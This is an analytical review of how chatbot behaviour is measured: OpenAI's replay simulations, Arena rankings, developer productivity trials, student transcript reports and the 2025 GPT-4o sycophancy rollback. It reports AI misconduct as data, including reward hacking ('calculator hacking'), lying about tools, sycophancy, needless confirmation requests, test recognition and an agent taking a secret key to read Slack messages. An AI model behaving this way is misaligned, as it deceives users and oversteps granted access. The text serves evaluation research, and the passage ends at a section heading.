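Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. The sample therefore omits conversations in which a patient uploads a hospital letter or someone uses a temporary chat to ask a sensitive question. If a fifth of all conversations were excluded and some behaviour were five times as common in them, its true rate would be 1.8 times the measured rate.

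The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm, and the other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as claiming to work on a task in the background. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first uses the previous model's rate of each behaviour as the forecast for the new model. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a suite of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, which covers only nine of the content behaviours. The researchers converted suite scores into forecast rates by fitting a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so a rate forecast need not be especially good to beat this one.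 The comparison is still relevant because OpenAI was using the suite for its launch decisions.

### Forecasts of direction

For a launch decision, it helps to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues list 27 comparisons between successive models for which both methods gave a forecast:

| Actual change in rate | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
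|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

When they included the behaviours that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right about 84% of large changes.

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five comparisons, three about extremism and two about help with violent wrongdoing. On extremism, no model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts, so the suite predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong. That is fair, since a suite on which every model gets a perfect score can't forecast a change. But the simulation's success on extremism is weak evidence. It forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is a difference of roughly one reply in the about 200,000 conversations available from GPT-5.2.

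Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change a lot, so a company can't use the 92% to judge how far to trust a particular forecast. A more useful figure is how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. It predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in ten of those, going by the rounded rates in the paper. This is encouraging, but the predicted size of the change could be far off. The simulation forecast that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, but the observed rate only fell from 5.5 to 5.0.

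### Forecasts of exact rates

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

Both figures are less impressive than they look. Some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any reasonable forecast will correlate highly with the outcome. For the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the observed rates at about 0.88, and the previous model's rates do so at about 0.87. The median errors are also nearly equal, at about 1.5 for each. The two methods made their mistakes on different behaviours, as some of the results show (all per 100,000 replies):

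| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Before they looked at the outcomes, the researchers had registered a formal test of whether the simulation beats the assumption of unchanged rates. It scores each forecast p by how improbable it makes the observed count:

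score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

K is the number of replies with the behaviour, N is the number of replies, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely determined this result. The simulation scored better on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts, and these differences almost cancelled out. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

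Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. That comparison is biased towards the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which the assumption of no change was badly wrong. The simulation had the smaller error for three of the other nine behaviours.

The simulation beat the forecasts from Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours and in the average score (p = 0.047), but this evidence is also weaker than that p-value would normally indicate. The forecasts that OpenAI registered on 6 March 2026, before the release, gave p = 0.13. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes. These gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected a mistake that had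 weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts, which changed the result to p = 0.047. They say this result should not count as confirmatory. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts from 74, a data-entry error, to 267.7, which removed the simulation's slight advantage over assuming that rates would not change. The paper reports all of these changes.

The simulation therefore provides information about what will change, but its errors have so far reduced accuracy about as much as that information has improved it. A company could try to correct for errors that affect old and new models alike. For instance, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would have changed it from 37 to about 54, much closer to the observed 63. Across the nine behaviours with the necessary figures,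 however, this correction would have reduced the average error only from about 1.5 to 1.4.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers intended. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release, their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to detect it before release. The result covers one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, and they describe it as limited evidence that the search would find others.

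The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, more than triple the earlier rate and about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own real conversations to GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two parts:

r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)]

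The first part measures the effect of using old conversations by comparing X's replies to openings from Y's conversations with X's replies to openings from its own conversations. The second measures how unrealistic the simulation is by comparing X in the simulation with X in the product, using the same kind of openings.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The use of old conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, which leaves a factor of at least 8 due to the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product, which they say they have since fixed.

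If they are right, better engineering could remove most of the large errors. But a company can do this analysis only after a release, when real conversations with X exist, so the company can't use the analysis to tell which of its current forecasts are wrong. The paper also doesn't include a ChatGPT forecast made with the corrected software.

Even a perfectly realistic simulation would have to predict rates that change over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI updated the system prompts. The researchers had taken conversation openings from a long period, and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

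### Simulated tools for coding agents

Tools make simulation harder because their results depend on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve this problem, but the model could then cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict.

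For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the results that each tool would have returned. They gave it four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result for the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

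The test used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. Another copy of GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the help matters, but not that the simulation is realistic in every respect. The judge was the same model as the simulator, so it may have missed the simulator's characteristic mistakes. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions to GPT-5.4 itself produced rates of misconduct similar to the real ones, which is more direct evidence of realism. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour.

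OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. The monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace chat messages on Slack.

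A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and both models had the same tasks, which a comparison of ordinary logs can't guarantee. But the result depends on how Astra responds to simulated tools, which were less convincing than in the earlier study. A judge mistook Astra's simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time. According to the card, employees' coding tasks also differ from those of outside customers.

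### Recognition of a test in simulation and in use

A replayed conversation should look ordinary to a model, because everything before its reply really happened. Williams and colleagues checked this in three ways with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or a real conversation. Other monitors searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for metagaming (reasoning about scoring or oversight).

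| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert misconduct) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

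By all three measures, the simulation is far closer to real use than the tests are. The first measure shows how recognisable the transcripts are, not whether the model noticed it was being tested while it worked. The separate copy relied largely on the format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

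The 26.80% is an average over fifteen tests for scheming, but roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs came from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation. The model mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of that test's runs and in none of the runs of eight other tests. Evaluation awareness therefore varies too much between tests for one average to describe it.

The results for Astra are less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, its chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those sessions came from several models, so OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. That is reasonable for the comparison with real sessions, but it doesn't explain why Astra's rate was more than three times Sol's on the same tasks. Either Astra is better at noticing that the tools are simulated, or it is more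 inclined to suspect a test anywhere. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by measuring Astra's rate in real sessions.

Even so, 9.6% is well below the rates in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples in its tests for deception and sabotage, and in 50.6% at its maximum amount of reasoning. All these rates include only awareness that a model puts in writing. The news site Transformer points out that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so its true rate may be higher.

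These rates don't show whether recognising a test changes a model's conduct. When OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol without the tasks in which either had expressed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer originally. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result, though unexpressed awareness still could.

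### Rare failures and unknown ones

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer ones, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky openings and then correcting for their share of real traffic. This is the same calculation as weighting adversarial and ordinary prompts by how common they are. Sampling more risky openings won't help if the danger comes from a new feature. If the new model can send emails and the old one couldn't, few old conversations will contain a request to send one.

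The researchers calculated how common a kind of misconduct that nobody has listed would have to be for them to find it. They assumed that their search always finds a behaviour with at least ten examples in the data. A behaviour that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 real conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten such behaviours, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

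Their search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about the search, and the only direct support for that assumption is the discovery of calculator hacking in hindsight. The researchers could test the assumption by planting ten examples of an invented kind of misconduct among real conversations and checking whether the search finds them.

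Another weakness is that several graders need the chain of thought to detect dishonesty. If less of future models' reasoning appears there, the forecast and observed rates of dishonest replies could both fall without any improvement in behaviour. The forecasts would still look accurate, because the same grader would miss the same kinds of replies before and after release. Agreement between forecast and outcome shows only that the simulation predicts the grader's results, so the grader needs a separate check.

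### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can replay WildChat conversations in place of OpenAI's private ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of behaviours in these replies with the rates in real use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

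Conversations that are two or three years old are therefore still somewhat useful, but individual forecasts can be badly wrong. In an analysis that included two more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They report errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours than for the others. These six are linked to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. All six are forms of dishonest or unhelpful conduct, a category for which Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of 3.6. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they calculated the two averages differently.

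Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for these forms of conduct rose from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a grader that sees only a confident answer has little evidence that the model had doubts.

WildChat can also be used to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the rankings from the two methods were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). This could mean that models' behaviour in everyday conversations predicts their behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more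 cautious explanation, that both methods mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model invents facts or follows instructions badly. In that case the agreement would be weak evidence about dangerous conduct.

They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models when it acts as judge. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference. A judge from another company would be a better check.

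Other developers could run their own simulations, but they would also need to compare them with real use. *CARE*, for example, acknowledges that its customer service simulator has not yet been tested this way. For ChatGPT, only OpenAI can make the comparison. It registered its forecasts in advance and published the unfavourable results, which makes selective reporting less likely. But it also chose the behaviours, the excluded conversations and the graders, and outsiders can't check how those choices affected the results unless they can see the conversations or consult someone independent who has examined them.

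## What users report about their own interactions

Outside researchers who can't see a company's logs can ask users about their conversations. Companies also ask users for feedback, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Requests for feedback differ in how much effort they take and in what users have to judge.

| Request | What the user does | What he is really judging |
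|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | clicks once | whether this reply pleases him now |
| Pairwise vote | picks the better of two replies | which reply looks better |
| Survey | answers questions about weeks or months of use | his general impression, often compared with a guess about life without AI |
| Diary | writes an entry soon after each task | what happened in that task |
| Report with a transcript | submits a conversation with his purpose and a verdict | whether he got what he wanted |

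Users can rate a response with one click, so companies can collect huge numbers of ratings, but a thumbs-down might mean a wrong fact, a refusal or an irritating tone. The ratings also don't show how much effort the exchange took or whether the user could use the result, as Ojewale and colleagues point out. Training a model on these ratings tends to make it please people, which was part of the problem with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

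### From votes to a ranking

The best-known collection of user judgements comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a Berkeley research project and was renamed Arena in January 2026. Visitors type any prompt and get replies from two unnamed models. They can continue the conversation, then vote for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so visitors can't favour a brand.

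Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the votes become a ranking. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single number for its strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, and software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If A wins 60% of its contests with B, then a − b is about 0.41. If B also wins 60% against C, the gap between A and C is 0.81, and the model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if no vote has compared them directly. The leaderboard rescales the strengths so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

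A single score hides disagreement between voters. If programmers prefer model A and novelists prefer model B, the ranking depends on how many of each group vote.

Chiang and colleagues report that the votes agree well with expert ratings, which is evidence that visitors don't click at random. But voters and experts both judge replies by reading them, and some faults are hard to spot that way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had human raters and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. These judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or contained bad grammar.

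The conversations are also short, averaging 1.3 turns in the first 240,000 votes. Arena votes therefore provide little information about long sessions in which a chatbot keeps misunderstanding a request.

### Agreement with benchmarks

Estimates of how well the Arena ranking matches benchmarks vary widely. For nine models, *Auto-Arena* (2024) gives rank correlations with the Arena ranking of 0.37 for GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), 0.56 for MMLU (the academic quiz) and 0.86 for Arena-Hard. *Project MPG* (2024) gives a rank correlation of 0.85 for MMLU, using a different set of models. The two MMLU figures do not necessarily conflict, because with only nine models a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

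Campbell and Fiske would have predicted the high figure for Arena-Hard from the methods it shares with Arena. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena and uses a language model to judge which replies people would prefer, so the two are similar in content and scoring. Exam questions are a more independent check, and their results agree less closely with Arena's.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (2025) reports that every kind of human evaluation it examined correlated, positively or negatively, with some benchmarks. Sections of MMLU on subjects such as nutrition and sociology were among the best predictors. This is mildly encouraging, but with so many benchmarks, a researcher would expect some correlations by chance.

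### Selective testing and style

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants of a model on the site and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

The objection is that every score contains some luck, so the best of several scores is on average too high, even if all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

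LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error and so didn't really differ. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two such scores benefits from that error.

The operators have the better case on how much testing several variants raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

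A rough calculation supports the operators' view of the size of the effect. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high. The model would then seem to win 53% of evenly matched contests, enough to gain several places on a crowded leaderboard but not to make a poor model look excellent. LMArena also says that any developer may test variants under a policy it published in March 2024. It promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants at once, it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive.

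Fresh votes remove luck, but they don't remove the advantage of picking the variant that Arena's voters like best. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that the operators' first response skipped this point. The operators, quoted in The Decoder, call helping models suit millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". It may be, if readers of the leaderboard care about those preferences. But a developer who chooses among 27 variants by voters' preferences could end up with the one with the most appealing manner.

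There is good evidence that a reply's style affects whether users prefer it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation so that models no longer got credit for them, which changed the ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone. The adjusted ranking isn't simply the true one, though, because some replies are longer because they are more complete, and the adjustment removes part of the credit for that too.

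### Rising standards

Voters can choose the better of two replies without any standard in mind, but to click "both are bad" they need an idea of what is good enough, and that idea can change.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. It included only fixed model versions, so the models couldn't have changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% overall. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

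Individual voters became harsher over time, so a change in who visited the site can't be the whole explanation. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI. The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both replies about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

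The researchers identified voters by internet address, so a "voter" could be a family or an office. They also couldn't read the prompts. Votes for the same models still got worse after the researchers controlled for language, topic and difficulty tags, but people may have learned to ask harder questions in ways that those tags don't capture.

If a chatbot's thumbs-up rate or satisfaction scores are lower this year than last, the company can't tell from these scores alone whether the chatbot got worse. Chen and colleagues address this by measuring the trend on other models that hadn't changed and subtracting it, which reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do something similar by keeping an old version in service for a small random group of users.

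### Developers and the time they saved

User surveys cover topics ranging from a chatbot's personality to its effect on someone's job. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI tools made them, and the median answer was three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard that would once have taken weeks but that nobody much needs.

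METR doubts the larger gains that respondents reported. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and judged that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier research on this subject, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

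The earlier research was a trial that let METR compare such impressions with a measurement. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI.

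| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. The margin of error on the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer, and even the lower end is far from the 20% reduction they estimated. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning for forecasts, which were less accurate than the developers' estimates.

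The developers had some ability to judge how long tasks would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The measured effect comes from the diary-like records they kept of their time on each task, some of which the researchers compared with screen recordings. Although the developers could report how long a task took, they couldn't tell how long it would have taken otherwise.

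That isn't surprising, because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. Each had about 15 tasks, ranging from minutes to hours, and could hardly have noticed a 19% difference from memory. The researchers could detect it only by pooling everyone's tasks. None of this explains why the developers erred in AI's favour, but they expected it to help, and some found working with it less effortful, which they may have mistaken for speed.

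The slowdown itself shouldn't be applied to current tools. The developers were using models from early 2025, and they knew their large, old projects unusually well, which left little for AI to add. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant also describes holding back some important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, so the trial measured the effect on the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

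That problem got much worse when METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (from 38% faster to 9% slower), and 47 new ones were an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers both figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

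METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these figures. Given which tasks are missing, it may well be, but nobody can tell from this experiment whether developers now judge their time savings better than they did in 2025. To find out, METR would need developers who are willing to have their use of AI on each task decided at random.

### Twenty-six students and their transcripts

MonitrLLM, which Ojewale and colleagues released in August 2026, asks more of users than the other methods do. When a student finishes a ChatGPT conversation that she wants to report, she clicks an icon in her browser and fills in five fields:

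1. a short description of the conversation
2. its purpose
3. how it went
4. a link to it
5. her satisfaction, from 1 to 5.

The software uses the link to fetch the full transcript and stores it with her answers. She can delete the report later.

In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports. The researchers dropped those whose links no longer worked, which left 194 from 25 students. Two researchers read each student's purpose and comments, then the transcript. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated that she hadn't achieved her goal.

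The average satisfaction rating was 4.19 out of 5, but the researchers found failures in 45 conversations, a rate they give as 23.1%.

| Main problem | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfaction with no clear cause | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts got nowhere | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual errors | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or missing ability | 1 | 4.00 |
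| Inadequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |
| No failure | 149 | 4.54 |

A high average can hide many failures when most conversations go well, but the students also rated failed conversations generously. Only 12 conversations got a 1 or 2, so at least 33 of the 45 failures got a 3 or higher. One student whose writing task went wrong added that "the feedback was still helpful". Another sent 16 follow-up messages, noticed that about a tenth of what ChatGPT told them was inaccurate, and gave the conversation a 4. People seem to give credit for help even when it falls short of what they asked for, and they may also forgive faults they expect from a chatbot.

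Some failures were also borderline. One student called some suggestions "really generic" but thought this was inevitable because ChatGPT knew little about the student. The researchers still counted this as a failure. They could also treat low ratings as evidence of failure, so their method partly accounts for the difference between the ratings for successes (4.54) and failures (3.02).

Conversations in which the student sent at least one follow-up message failed 30.0% of the time, 2.5 times the rate for single exchanges (12.0%). Ojewale and colleagues treat long conversations as a sign of difficulty rather than of engagement. This is a useful warning to companies that measure success by counting messages, but follow-ups don't necessarily cause failure. A bad first reply gives the student a reason to write again, and harder tasks need more messages. Coding requests had the most follow-ups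 and one of the highest failure rates. A company couldn't use follow-ups to detect failures either, since 70% of the conversations that had them succeeded.

The students chose which conversations to report, which could have raised or lowered the reported failure rate. If they were twice as likely to report a failure as a success, the true rate was about 13%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because failures were embarrassing or tiresome to write up, it was about 38%. The researchers had encouraged them to report at least one conversation a day, which would have produced 364 reports, so students could have left out many conversations. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding an option that automatically collects a random share of conversations. Comparing the failure rate in that sample with the rate in the voluntary reports would show whether students over-report or under-report failures.

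### Which questions users can answer

Users are the best source on what they were trying to do. They can also say whether they could use the result, as long as the researcher asks late enough. A student knows at once that some code won't run, but she may not learn that her essay's argument was weak until she gets the essay back. Someone who asks for advice may not be able to judge it until they have tried it. Asking users again a few days later would catch some of these failures.

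Users can also report behaviour that surprises them. One student complained that ChatGPT kept giving her entirely new commands instead of adjusting the old ones. A designer of coding tests might not think to check for this, and a researcher can confirm it from the transcript. But because users' expectations change, these reports are better for discovering a behaviour than for measuring how often it happens.

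Users can miss factual errors because they often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. The pilot's seven conversations with factual errors include only those in which students noticed the errors. One student who asked for 25 reputable sources found that only four were useful, but a less careful student might have cited all 25 and given a rating of 5. Someone who knows the subject has to check the transcript, though the student can help by marking the claims she relied on.

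Users also can't reliably say how much time they saved. Researchers will learn more by asking people to record how long the work takes as they do it, and estimating the time saved from a randomised comparison.

Harm to other people is the hardest kind for users to report, since they may never hear of it or may not see it as harm. If a chatbot wrongly takes a man's side in a quarrel with his sister, he is likely to give the response a thumbs-up. A researcher would have to ask the sister to find out how the advice affected her.

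## Reports from testers, complainants and affected outsiders

The sister might also complain before a researcher asks her. Unsolicited reports like hers come from people who were surprised, annoyed or harmed, so they are not a representative sample of users. Expert testers' impressions are also hard to weigh, because a remark that a model feels wrong has no score or margin of error. Twice at OpenAI, people noticed a serious problem that the company's own measurements had missed or not yet detected.

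### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made the model flatter people. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and newer data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used to reward the model in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

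The company had four main kinds of evidence before the launch:

- **Offline evaluations.** These are sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations.** These dealt mostly with malicious users, along with sensitive topics such as suicide and health.
- **An A/B test.** A small group of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. They seemed to like it.
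- **Expert testers.** Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, already discouraged it. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well.

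The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. On the 25th, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered a user who wrote that the model felt "very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Dozens of people posted examples on Reddit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, mention someone who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore an earlier version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It later acknowledged more serious effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

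The favourable evidence was less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up data to train the model and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both. Someone quoted in Fortune also suggests that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons but annoy people once every answer flatters them. This is plausible, but the complaints came from the most vocal users, so they don't establish that most users disliked the update. OpenAI had good reason to withdraw it either way, because the flattery broke the company's own rules.

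OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would comment before the general release. It said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

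The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. One sign of trouble that month was that Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A system that sorted messages into complaints and praise would have filed these emails as praise.

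### The value of the testers' unease

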